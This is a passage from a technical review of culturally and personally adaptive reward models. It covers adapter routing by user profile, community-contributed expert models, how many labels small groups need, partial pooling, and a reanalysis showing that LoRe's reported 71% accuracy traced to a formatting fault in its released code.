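Sun and colleagues note that a real profile may be incomplete, inaccurate or unavailable for privacy reasons. If the profile gives the wrong country, the router will choose adapters for that country without any warning. Because only the two highest-scoring adapters are active, even a small error in the profile can replace one adapter with another when the second and third scores are nearly equal.

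DEM-MoE gives every new rater the same default embedding, a random list of numbers fixed when the model is created. These numbers carry no information about the typical rater, so the average of the trained embeddings would be a more sensible default. To handle missing attributes, a developer could randomly delete parts of the profiles during training so that the router learns to work without them.

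Routing by profile also requires collecting sensitive data. CuMA's profiles include religion and ethnicity, which many users would not want to give a chatbot. Removing names does not make such profiles anonymous. In the doctor–patient data, the 589 raters had 478 different profiles, so most profiles must have belonged to just one person. Routing by country alone would reveal much less, but the router would lose whatever the other attributes contribute.

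Accurate profiles can still lead to stereotyping. Suppose a Muslim user asks which wine to serve guests. A router that has learned Muslims' average preferences may favour answers that steer the user away from wine. The hidden state also encodes the request and could outweigh the profile, but this isn't guaranteed. Xu and colleagues advise treating DEM-MoE's outputs as estimates of a perspective and pairing them with judgments from real people. Sun and colleagues marked the potential risks question in their publication checklist as not applicable.

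Adjusting the router afterwards may not remove a stereotype. In *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (2026), reweighting the router of OLMoE, a language model made of routed experts, reduced its preference for stereotyped sentences by only 0.6 percentage points. OLMoE's experts are not cultural adapters, but the result suggests that stereotypes may not be confined to a few experts whose influence a developer can reduce.

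### Adding a reward head to CuMA

If a developer gave CuMA a reward head, the hidden state would depend on the profile d through the chosen adapters, and the score would be

r(x, y, d) = w · h_d(x, y)

Training would use the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers, with the labeller's profile as d. Each choice from four answers in Community Alignment would supply three pairs, each comparing the preferred answer with one of the others.

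CuMA's accuracy of 57.20% on Community Alignment is encouraging, but we can't predict from it how well the same routing would work in a reward model. CuMA's language model sees all four answers at once and picks one, while a reward model has to score each answer on its own.

The router would also need to change. CuMA chooses adapters for each token, so two answers to the same prompt can pass through different adapters, and part of the gap between their scores could come from the adapters rather than the answers. Training would correct this for the kinds of answer in the data, but perhaps not for the unusual answers that a policy may produce. Choosing the adapters once, from the prompt and the profile, would put both answers through the same network.

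Speed would also matter more for a reward model than for a chatbot. CuMA's smaller adapters took 124.5 milliseconds to produce the first word, compared with 45.5 for a single LoRA adapter. Most of that time is spent processing the input and choosing adapters. A chatbot user would hardly notice the delay, but a reward model does almost nothing except process input, and it has to score a very large number of answers during training.

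A cheaper test is possible before anyone builds this. One of CuMA's training methods, direct preference optimization, teaches a language model from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The trained model implies a reward for every answer:

β · log(P(y | x, d) / P_start(y | x, d))

P is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, P_start is that probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant. A developer could use this formula to score unseen pairs from PRISM and compare CuMA's accuracy with that of a dense model that reads the same profiles. Replacing each person's profile with a random one would then show how much of the accuracy depends on having the right profile.

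## Can a community add its own expert model?

In the designs so far, one developer trains all the parts, even when each part serves a different group. A community could instead train its own model and give it to the developer. The idea comes from *Modular Pluralism*, in which six small political models write comments for a larger model. The small models do not score anything, so they would need further training before they could serve as reward models.

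### Three ways to use a comment

*Modular Pluralism* builds each community model by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, to predict the next word in that community's texts. This training uses no preference labels. The large model can be a closed commercial one, because the method needs only its answers and the probabilities it assigns to words.

The steerable mode selects one community's comment, and the distributional mode averages answer probabilities over all the communities. In a third mode, called "Overton" after the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable, the large model reads all the comments and summarises them in one answer.

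Distributional mode takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the large model gives based on each community's comments. For example, if two communities have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives option A a probability of 0.9 based on the first community's comments and 0.2 based on the second's, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

All three modes helped. In steerable mode, for example, ChatGPT had to decide whether a value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. It was right 73.0% of the time with the comments, 60.0% without them, and 65.9% with an instruction to consider diverse values. But none of the comparison systems received comments from unmodified Mistral, so part of the gain may come simply from consulting a second model.

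A community also has little control over how its advice is used. In Overton mode, an automatic check found that the final answer reflected only about half of the comments, and that about a third of the answer's sentences did not follow from any comment.

### Adding a missing culture

The six political models helped most with American opinion and least with Nigerian opinion on the international survey questions of GlobalOpinionQA. When the large model was the base version of Llama 2 13B, adding them increased the distance between its answers and Nigerians' real answers from 0.274 to 0.296.

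The team therefore trained new experts on CultureBank, a collection of cultural knowledge from online communities, with one expert per continent. They added either the Asian or the African expert to the original six and changed nothing else. The Asian expert reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and the African expert reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same, which suggests that the improvement came from the new expert's content and not just from adding a seventh comment.

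These reductions are small, about 0.02 on distances of around 0.3, partly because of the averaging. If all seven experts have equal weights, the new one supplies a seventh of the result, so even an expert that led the large model to a country's exact answers would cut the distance by only about 14%. A larger weight for the African expert would help Nigeria more, but it would also affect the answers for Japan unless the weights depend on the country.

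Replacing the political experts with the continental ones did not help. With ChatGPT as the large model, the average distance was 0.316 for the political experts, 0.322 for the continental ones and 0.300 for both together. The paper reports the same order for Llama 2 13B, but its figures for the political experts are identical to those it gives elsewhere for the 7B model, so that comparison may mix two models. Continents are also a very coarse way to divide cultures, since Japan and India share an expert.

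### Sixty-one contributed models

One team trained all of those experts, whereas Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected models from other researchers for *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*. They contacted 236 researchers, received 61 language models, and combined up to 32 of them using 14 existing methods. Some methods send each question to one model, some have the models revise their answers using one another's, and some merge the models' weights.

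The table shows accuracy on two of their tests of human diversity. CulturalBench has questions about everyday customs around the world, and Value Kaleidoscope has questions about whether a value supports or opposes an action. Always giving the most common answer would score about 50% on either.

| System | CulturalBench (%) | Value Kaleidoscope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single contributed model | 61.6 | 53.7 |
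| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 236B | 64.8 | 55.2 |
| 32 models revising their answers | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| 32 models in an optimised network (Heterogeneous Swarms) | 68.6 | 65.7 |
| 32 models with a joint search over weights (Model Swarms) | 68.0 | 77.3 |

The gain in cultural knowledge is modest, up to four points over the best large model. The gain on values is 21 points, but it comes from Model Swarms, which searches for weights that do well on a development set. Llama and DeepSeek had no such tuning in this comparison. Both large models date from 2024, and Feng and colleagues did not repeat these two tests with the 2026 models they used elsewhere in the paper.

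The contributors were academics who took part by agreeing to the use of a model they had already released. To look beyond this group, Feng and colleagues ran a small test with four models from contributors they consider under-represented. One model came from a university outside the top American research tier, one came from a non-profit institute, and two specialise in many languages. The team combined the models in three ways and tested them on six tasks, including CulturalBench. One method, Sparta Alignment, consistently beat the best individual model.

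Feng and colleagues say that this shows feasibility, not a causal effect of under-represented contributors, because they did not compare matched pools with and without those contributors' models. Four ordinary models might have gained as much from working together. None of the four models in the study was trained by a cultural community on its own texts or preferences.

Accepting outside models also has risks. When Feng and colleagues put two deliberately harmful models into a pool of eight, a router that read the models' descriptions sent 82–93% of questions to those two. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 65% to 19%. When the models instead revised their answers together, accuracy fell only from 66% to 63%.

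### Do general models already know what communities prefer?

A community has less reason to supply its own expert model if a general model can infer the community's preferences from a description. Lin and Wei (2026) tested this in *CommunityBench* with 12,149 examples from 6,919 topic forums on Reddit. They gave 17 language models a written profile of a forum and asked, among other things, which of several comments its members had preferred.

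With four options on average, guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 40.3%, and GPT-4o reached 38.6%. Predicting how support was spread over the options was even harder. Accuracy was also lower for small communities, which are the most likely to need an expert model.

GPT-4o did much better at naming the subreddit behind a set of comments and votes, with 84.3% accuracy. But it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the votes, so it could evidently recognise a community mostly from its topics and language, without knowing what its members like.

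Lin and Wei trained one model on many subreddits together and used it to predict individuals' survey answers. They did not test experts supplied by communities. Feng and colleagues later ran their contributed models on CommunityBench and found that performance rose as the pool grew from 8 to 32 models. Those models did not come from the subreddits in the test, so it remains unknown whether a community's own expert would predict that community's preferences better.

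*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer by training small models to tell highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones in 15 subreddits. It measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random highly upvoted comment above a random ordinary one. GPT-4o reached at most 0.62, even when given a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to. The models trained on votes did clearly better, but giving each subreddit its own model added almost nothing. Separate models averaged 0.74, and a single model trained on all 15 subreddits reached 0.73.

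### An expert model or an adapter?

The six experts in *Modular Pluralism* are LoRA adapters on one Mistral backbone, so experts and adapters differ less than their names suggest. A community's control depends on how much its expert or adapter shares with the others.

| | A full model of its own | A separate adapter | An adapter with shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can train it? | The community, from any starting model | The community, if the backbone is public | The community can fit its own part, but the developer trains the rest |
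| Can the community inspect it? | Yes, by testing it alone | Yes, by running it on the backbone | Only in part, because other groups' labels also affect its scores |
| Can the community update it? | At any time | At any time, but it must retrain when the backbone changes | Only its own part |
| Can the community withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | Its labels still influence the shared parameters |
| Memory for 50 groups (7B models, 16-bit) | About 700 GB | About 14 GB plus 50 adapters | About 14 GB plus smaller adapters |

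CuMA's router picks from eight adapters that belong to no particular culture, so a community has no part of its own to inspect or withdraw. A full model gives the most control, but few communities have the skills and computers to train one. Feng and colleagues hope for tools that turn written feedback into a specialised model.

Withdrawing a model is also harder than deleting its file. The three best methods in Feng and colleagues' ranking all train the contributed models further, using the other models' answers or weights, so if a contributor leaves, someone has to rebuild the system without their model. With reward models, a policy trained on a community's scores also keeps what it learned after the community withdraws its model.

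The amount of computation experts add depends on whether they advise a larger model or judge answers themselves. *Modular Pluralism* estimates that six 7B advisers add about 10% to the computation of a 405B model. This estimate leaves out the extra computation in distributional mode, in which the large model has to run once per comment. As judges, six 7B experts would need six times as much computation as one 7B reward model. Adapters save memory but little computation if a developer needs every group's score, because each adapter changes the hidden states and the answer must pass through the backbone again. Only small heads on shared features can score an answer for all groups in a single pass.

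Separate experts could also make errors that are more independent than those of adapters on one backbone. The adapters all miss whatever the backbone fails to represent, so a policy can exploit the same weakness in every one. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but if they always make the same errors, it stays at 70%. This calculation applies only to questions with one right answer, not to differences in taste.

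Contributed full models are not necessarily independent, since 47 of the 61 were built on Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1. On one set of open-ended questions, two different models gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 57% for one model answering twice. The models do differ, but these figures don't measure how often they would make the same mistake when judging an answer.

### Turning an adviser into a judge

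A judge has to give each answer a numerical score. A community language model could do this without further training, using the same kind of formula as CuMA's implied reward, which compares the trained model's probability for an answer with the starting model's. But the community model has learned only from texts, so its score would measure how typical an answer is of the community's writing, not how much members would like it. A model trained on a sarcastic forum would favour sarcastic answers, even if members want plain ones from a chatbot. It would be better to replace the model's final layer with a reward head and train it on members' choices between answers.

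Votes are an easily collected substitute for such choices. *ValueScope* (Park, Li et al., 2024) trained a separate model for each of 13 subreddits to predict a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. The models ranked 73.9% of comment pairs correctly, but they needed the post's title and the comment's time to reach this accuracy, because votes depend on timing as well as content. A chatbot's answer has no comparable posting time, and people may judge it differently from a comment by another member.

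The scores must also be comparable. A good comment may earn thousands of votes in a large subreddit and a dozen in a small one, so adding up predicted votes would let the largest community decide.

Several studies have built some of these pieces. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a user study in which moderators saw scores from models trained on their own subreddit's votes. *ComPO* (2024) reports that a single reward model predicts preferences better when its input includes the subreddit's name, but the study did not use that reward model to train the model that writes answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their detectors could serve as reward models, but they did not test this.

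Sparta Alignment, the method that did best in the four-model test, uses contributed models as judges during training. Two models answer the same instruction, the others vote on the answers, and all the models then train on the winning and losing answers. Winning raises a model's reputation, which gives its later votes more weight. However, the judges have not learned any community's preferences, and the reputation rule could work against a minority. An expert model with unusual preferences would tend to write answers that the others vote against, so it would lose contests and its own votes would count for less.

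No study yet seems to have trained a policy on scores from a judge that a community itself trained on its members' choices between chatbot answers. The seven country reward models from SCPO were trained on such choices, but by researchers, and the people who supplied the ratings had no say in how the models worked.

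## How many labels does a small or new group need?

A community that wants its own judge has to collect its members' choices between answers. Both the number of choices and the number of people making them matter. One choice from each of 200 people usually represents a community better than ten choices from each of 20.

### Labels and people

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that shows why. Suppose m people, drawn at random from a population, each label n pairs. A developer can measure a reward model's average loss on those pairs but wants to know its average loss over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − q, the two differ by at most

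(1/(3m)) · [a + √(a² + 18·a·m·(W/n + B))], where a = ln(2/q)

The loss runs from 0 to 1. W, the within-person variance, measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same person. B, the between-person variance, measures how much people's average losses differ. Adding labels per person shrinks W/n but doesn't change B, so the bound never reaches zero with a fixed number of people, whereas adding people shrinks the whole expression.

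Labels from the same person are not independent, because they share that person's tastes. The proof therefore treats each person's average loss as one independent observation, with variance W/n + B.

The theorem is about individuals, but it also applies to a model of one culture, because a culture is a population of individuals. The table uses invented values of W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, with q = 0.05. The fourth column shows how many labels, each from a different person, would estimate the average loss equally well.

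| People | Labels each | Total labels | Equivalent labels from separate people | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | 0.156 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 | 0.149 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 | 0.148 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 714 | 0.030 |

Increasing the number of labels from 20 to 200 therefore helps little if they all come from the same 20 people in a culture, while collecting the 200 labels from 200 people cuts the bound by two thirds.

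This bound covers a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound for a trained model, but it also grows, slowly, with the variety of models that training could produce. Group-specific parts add to that variety. If the groups agree with one another, these parts require more labels and bring no benefit.

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest with one label per person. Personal weights can't easily use this design because they need several labels from the same person, but a country's weights can use one label from each of many people. Zhang and colleagues report that the median annotator in Community Alignment supplied 67 comparisons. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more people would probably have given more information about the five countries, though recruiting and instructing each extra annotator costs money.

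The same reasoning suggests that a model meant for new countries needs training data from many countries, and that adding more labels from the same five would help much less. This is an inference, because the theorem assumes random sampling and researchers don't choose a dataset's countries at random. CuMA's good results on held-out profiles don't contradict the inference, since those profiles came from countries in the training data.

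### Partial pooling

A developer with few labels from a group does not have to choose between the group's own weights and everybody's. Partial pooling, a standard statistical technique, writes the group's weights as

w_g = w_shared + δ_g

and adds a penalty, λ · ‖δ_g‖², to the usual loss. With λ = 0, each group gets separate weights. With a very large λ, every δ_g is close to zero and all groups share one reward. In between, a group departs from the shared weights only as far as its labels justify.

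Eldagla and colleagues use this form for individuals, although their personal terms did not improve accuracy on real data. They penalise the length of Vδ, which is the change to the complete reward head, rather than the length of δ, so rotating or rescaling the features does not change the penalty.

The effect is easiest to see with a single number, such as a group's weight on formality. Let τ² be the variance of the true weight across groups, and σ²/n the variance of a group's own estimate from n labels. The best compromise gives the group's own estimate a weight of

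τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

and gives the rest to the average over groups. If σ² is 50 times τ², this becomes n/(n + 50), as if every group started with 50 imaginary labels from the average group. Suppose the average weight on formality is 0.4 and one group's labels suggest 1.0.

| Labels | Weight on the group's own estimate | Resulting weight on formality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
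| 100 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The 50 is only an example. It should be smaller if groups differ a lot and larger if they are much alike.

The formula also assumes independent labels, so it gives too much weight to a sample with many labels from few people. With the same ratio of within-person to between-person variance as in the first table, 500 labels from 20 people carry about as much information as 86 labels from separate people, so their weight should be 0.63, not 0.91.

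Partial pooling reduces the average error over all groups, but it can hurt a small group with unusual preferences. With ten labels, the estimate for such a group keeps only a sixth of the group's difference from the average. The average may also be a poor reference point, because British and American labels dominate PRISM. A developer could pull each country towards the average of similar countries instead of giving every country equal weight. This suggestion is an inference from the statistics and would need testing.

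### Five ratings per person

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied this formula to 1,394 PRISM participants. It kept a pooled reward model fixed and fitted a line for each person to convert the model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. The typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 with partially pooled lines.

Partial pooling did worse than the common line with around three ratings per person, but better with five or more. Fitting a separate line for each person took 20 ratings per person to match the common line.

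These results support the technique but provide little evidence about preferences. Raising or stretching all of a person's predicted ratings does not change their order, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without partial pooling. Most of the improvement remained when Raj scrambled the reward scores, so that part came from learning who gives high or low ratings in general.

The method made predictions worse for 28% of people. Because it pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters. Country would be a poor substitute for a person's own ratings here, since region had no significant effect on how people used the scale.

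Raj estimates τ² by taking the variance of the separate estimates and subtracting the part that sampling noise explains. This works well with 1,394 people, but with seven countries the estimate would come from only seven numbers.

### Does the training data contain the right differences?

A few labels are enough for a group only if the shared features already include what its members care about. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies this condition for individuals who each have their own weights on shared features. Kang calls it decision-relevant user diversity, which means that people's weight vectors must together cover every direction in feature space that could change which answer is best for someone.

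Suppose the learned features contain an error e, a vector with one entry per feature. Person i's labels can reveal it only through w_i · e, the change it makes to that person's reward. Averaged over people, the squared change is

eᵀGe, where G is the average of w_i w_iᵀ

If G has full rank, every error changes at least one person's reward, so that person's labels can correct it. Kang proves that full rank guarantees diversity. With diversity, a simple learner that always fits the best model to its data has a bounded total loss from bad recommendations, however long it runs. For a fixed dataset, the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the accepted average loss, so each halving of the loss requires the same number of extra labels.

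Kang also argues that diversity is necessary. Without it, two models could fit the labels almost equally well and still recommend different answers, and the total loss would keep growing with the logarithm of time.

The argument that diversity is necessary has a weakness. Kang assumes that each person's best answer beats all others by a fixed margin, and that the possible models form a closed and bounded set. Two models that give everyone nearly the same scores must then also recommend the same answers, so these assumptions seem to guarantee diversity. The result for fixed datasets does not list diversity as an assumption. Kang's online simulation doesn't settle whether diversity is necessary, because it used a single problem with ten diverse users.

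Diversity matters more for people outside the training data, whom the theorems do not cover. An error that affects nobody in the training data may still affect a new group. Suppose 95% of labels come from people who care only about formality, with weights (1, 0), and 5% from people who care only about deference, with weights (0, 1). G then has 0.95 and 0.05 on its diagonal. It has full rank, but an error in the deference feature counts one nineteenth as much as an equal error in formality. In Kang's bound, the number of labels grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest difference in loss that training must detect, so a difference one tenth as large needs about 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee. If the 5% are missing, the model cannot learn anything about deference from the labels.

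A dataset dominated by one culture may be broader than this. Zhang and colleagues found a wide spread of values within every country they surveyed, so a large American sample may cover most of the features that matter to people in other countries. It will lack features that hardly any Americans care about, such as Korean verb endings.

The number of weight vectors also limits how many features the data can cover. With one vector for each of Community Alignment's five countries, G has a rank of at most five, so it cannot cover eight features. A developer should therefore learn the features with one vector per person, then freeze the features and fit the countries' weights. This is also an inference, since Kang studied only individuals.

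### A separate network that reads examples

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), an early few-shot method for groups, trains a separate transformer to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. It doesn't need to fit new weights for a new group. Zhao and colleagues tested it on survey answers from 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries.

A frozen language model first turns each question and answer option into a list of numbers. The separate network then receives some of these lists with the share of the group that chose each option, and predicts the shares for the others. Each training step picks a group at random and splits its questions into examples and test questions. The network therefore learns to predict a group's answers from examples, and at test time it does the same for a group that was not in the training data.

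With 15 or 20 examples, depending on the language model, GPO beat the next-best method by 7.1% on the American groups and 8.4% on the countries. Its predictions for Nigeria improved with fewer than ten examples, while methods trained only on Nigerian examples improved slowly. One of those methods, a separate reward model for each group, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues suspect it overfitted the small sample.

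Each of these 15 examples, however, gives the answers of a whole survey sample, often around a thousand people, rather than one person's label. It therefore contains almost none of the noise from individual differences that affects a sample of 20. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test on individual Americans, using 12 of each person's answers to predict 18 others, and GPO again did best. Both tests used multiple-choice opinion questions, not choices between chatbot answers.

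GPO also did better on the American data when it was trained on more groups, which fits the argument that a model needs to learn from many groups to work well on new ones.

### What about a thousand labels?

The seven countries in SCPO give some evidence on larger samples. The table below gives rough numbers of training pairs, estimated from the test-set sizes inferred earlier and the 85% of each country's participants that Oh and colleagues used for training. The other columns show how ordinary fine-tuning on a country's labels changed held-out accuracy.

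| Country | Training pairs (estimated) | Change on OpenAssistant (points) | Change on Tülu (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 700 | +9.3 | +0.6 |
| South Africa | 1,600 | −2.3 | −1.9 |
| Israel | 1,600 | +2.9 | −0.1 |
| Canada | 2,000 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| New Zealand | 2,000 | +6.0 | +4.1 |
| Australia | 2,300 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Chile | 2,600 | +5.5 | 0.0 |

The gains do not rise with the number of labels. Mexico, which had the fewest labels, gained the most on the weaker model, but its 9.3-point gain amounts to only about 11 test pairs. On the stronger model, a thousand or more labels barely helped most countries.

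Results for adapting to new tasks are more encouraging. In *GRAM* (2025), a general reward model adapted well to summarisation or harmlessness with only 1,000 to 3,000 labelled pairs. With 3,000 summarisation pairs, it performed about as well as a model trained on 92,000. But a new task may change what counts as a good answer much more than a new country does, so the same number of labels may improve the model less for a new country.

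### Small groups are also the hardest to test

If a model has a true accuracy of p, its measured accuracy on N independent pairs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.6 and N = 200, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If 20 people supplied those 200 pairs, with the variances in the first table, it would rise to about 5.8 points.

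If two models are tested on the same 200 pairs, and one is right and the other wrong on 15% of them, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A gain of two points would need about 1,500 independent test pairs to reach two standard errors, which is probably more than a small group can spare.

Labels kept for testing can't be used for training. Cross-validation reduces this loss by dividing the labellers into, say, five sets, then training a model on four sets and testing it on the fifth, until each set has been used for testing. The developer should divide the labellers rather than the pairs, because otherwise the test will partly measure how well the model has learned individual labellers' preferences.

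Testing a method across many groups is easier than testing one group's model. With 50 groups of 200 pairs each, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.4 points. A developer could use such a test to choose the penalty strength for all small groups, but it would not show whether a particular group had lost accuracy.

### Choices at 10, 100 and 1,000 labels

The following recommendations are all inferences, because most of the evidence comes from individuals, surveys and tasks. They assume that most labels come from different people.

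With ten labels, the shared reward is the safest choice. A heavily penalised weight vector is worth trying only if it has already helped other small groups on average. In studies of individuals, ten labels per person were enough to help the simulated people tested by Barreto and colleagues, but not the real people tested by Eldagla and colleagues. If national survey data exists, a network like GPO could use it to estimate where a country's opinions differ, but those differences would need checking against people's choices between answers.

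A hundred labels are enough to try partial pooling with about eight shared features. In the n/(n + 50) example, the group's own estimate would get two thirds of the weight. An adapter with tens of thousands of parameters per matrix would probably still overfit.

A developer with a few hundred labels and many unlabelled answers can also train a simple classifier on a language model's hidden states, then use it to label the remaining answers. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that language models trained on these labels improved, though almost all the judging was done by other language models. The paper also reports that earlier alignment training can erase unusual preferences from the hidden states, so a developer working with a minority culture should try a model from before that stage.

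With 1,000 labels, a developer can reasonably test a full reward head or a small adapter, still with a penalty for moving away from the shared model. *GRAM* supports this by analogy, though the Tülu results suggest that either may add little to a strong shared model. The developer should use cross-validation to compare the head or adapter with the shared model, and keep the shared model unless the addition is clearly better. If only 20 people supplied the 1,000 labels, the developer should recruit more people first.

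## Do group or personal parts predict real preferences better than one shared reward?

A group's own part is worth keeping only if it predicts new choices better than the shared reward does, however many labels the group has. Most direct tests concern individuals, not countries. On real choices, personal parts have usually improved predictions only slightly or not at all, but one published result seemed to be a clear exception.

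### LoRe's 71%

Bose and colleagues presented LoRe at a machine learning workshop in 2025 and tested its personal weights on 1,286 PRISM participants. They learned the shared reward features from half of the participants and treated the other half as new people. On average, each participant supplied fewer than four labelled pairs for fitting the weights.

LoRe reached 71.0% held-out accuracy, both for people in the training data and for new people. A pooled reward model on the same frozen hidden states reached 64.0% for people in the training data and 61.0% for new people, or 62.5% overall. The overall gain of 8.5 points from four labels per person is surprisingly large. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, a personal model with five labels per person did worse than a pooled one.

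Eldagla and colleagues then found a fault in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list. When a template turned both into text for the model, the rejected answer kept the list's punctuation, so a preferred "Yes" and a rejected "No" would become Yes and ['No']. A model could get almost every pair right by giving low scores to answers in brackets, without learning anything about preferences. The test pairs had the same brackets, so this shortcut also raised held-out accuracy.

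When both answers were formatted the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly that of the pretrained reward model without personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second error, in LoRe's optional penalty on features that deviate from the pretrained reward head. The code had loaded a column of an unrelated internal matrix instead of that head.

They report that LoRe's authors, in private correspondence, attributed the high published accuracies to the formatting fault. No public correction seems to have appeared. But the fault doesn't fully explain the published figures. A model that could see the brackets should have scored nearer 98% than 71%, and the pooled model should have learned to use them too. The released code may differ from the code behind the published table. Until someone explains the gap, the 71.0% is not usable evidence for personal weights.

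### Other tests on PRISM

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) repeated the comparison with almost the same selection of participants, and LoRe scored below the pooled model. *P-GenRM* (2026) did not test LoRe, but its pooled model beat two other personal methods by at least five points. The table shows overall accuracy on PRISM in percent.

| Model | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | *P-GenRM*, 8B model |
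|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.5 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.0 | not tested |
| VPL | 61.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 61.5 | 56.7 |

Raj also trained a pooled model on PRISM, and its result was more stable. It reached 64.0% on people not in the training data. Kang cites another study in which reward models without personal parts often matched or beat models that had them.

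The method in *One Adapts to Any* did beat the pooled model. It learns a common starting point for everyone's weights, chosen so that a single training step on a few labels gives good personal weights. Its accuracy was 65.3% with hidden states from a newer reward model and 64.9% with those from an older one. Most competing methods apparently used the older one too, so the like-for-like gain is about half a point. Without the common starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1%, so the personal weights helped only when they stayed close to a good shared solution.

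For the tenth of participants whose preferences it predicted least accurately, the same method was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model may predict the opposite of what people with unusual tastes prefer, but chance could also produce a similar figure. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

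### Summaries and chatbot battles

*PerSPL* (2026) compared LoRe with a pooled model on two other datasets of real choices. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers, LoRe scored 81.3% and the pooled model 80.3% for people in the training data. For new people, the scores were 78.4% and 78.1%. Results varied by two to three points between runs, so these gains are weak evidence that LoRe predicts better.

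On Reddit summaries, with 100 labels from each person in the training data, LoRe had a larger lead over the pooled model. It scored 65.3% against 63.2% for those people, and 68.4% against 64.3% for new ones. But for both sets of people, the pooled model scored slightly below the unmodified reward model whose hidden states it used, so it was a weak baseline. In *One Adapts to Any*, a pooled model reached 67.8% on the same dataset, and LoRe beat it by only half a point.

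Training details can matter more than personal weights. *PerSPL* includes a model with the same kind of reward head and the same labels as LoRe but a different training procedure. It scored 69.5% for people in the training data, four points above LoRe. So when two separately trained models differ by a point or two, it is hard to tell whether personalisation is the cause.

### Setting the personal term to zero

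Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem in their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, by testing one trained model with and without its personal terms. As in partial pooling, each person's weights are a shared term, w̄, plus a personal term, δ_u. After training, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and measure accuracy again. If the personal terms have learned anything useful, accuracy should drop.

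They applied this to 200 Community Alignment annotators who had judged answers in English, half of whom supplied at least 225 pairs each. Setting the personal terms to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The shared direction, V w̄, still beat the pretrained reward model by about three points (67% against 64%). LoRe, run on the corrected data, scored about three points below the pretrained model. It had largely memorised its training pairs, scoring 99.5% on those and 61% on the test pairs.

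Removing the penalty on the personal terms, in case it had suppressed a real signal, made no difference (−0.0012 ± 0.0024). Neither did looking only at the 141 people with at least 200 pairs.

Eldagla and colleagues next tested few-shot adaptation. They trained on 140 people, froze the shared parameters, and fitted a personal term for each of the other 60.

| Labelled pairs from the new person | Shared direction only (%) | With a personal term (%) | Difference (points) |
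|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With five labels, the personal term lowered accuracy by 1.24 percentage points. Three runs are too few to be sure of the size of that loss, but the term showed no sign of a gain at any number of labels. The shared direction beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points on the new people without needing any labels from them.

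In a further check, 941 annotators were split at random into two halves, and a shared direction was fitted to each. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the other half's own direction did (67.0% versus 67.2% accuracy).

Much of the shared gain must come from features specific to each dataset, such as its prompts, answers and instructions to annotators, rather than from what everybody likes in an answer. The direction learned on PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below both the pretrained model's 63.6% and the 70.5% of the direction learned on Community Alignment itself. These figures come from a separate fit on a single split.

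SCPO's country-level gains may have the same source. Its small reward model gained 3.6 points on average from ordinary fine-tuning on one country's PRISM labels. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiment, a single shared direction gained 4.3 points on PRISM (from 59.0% to 63.3%) without any information about country. The results are not directly comparable because the two studies used different pretrained models and test pairs, but a pooled model could plausibly have matched the country models.

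### Could the test have missed real differences?

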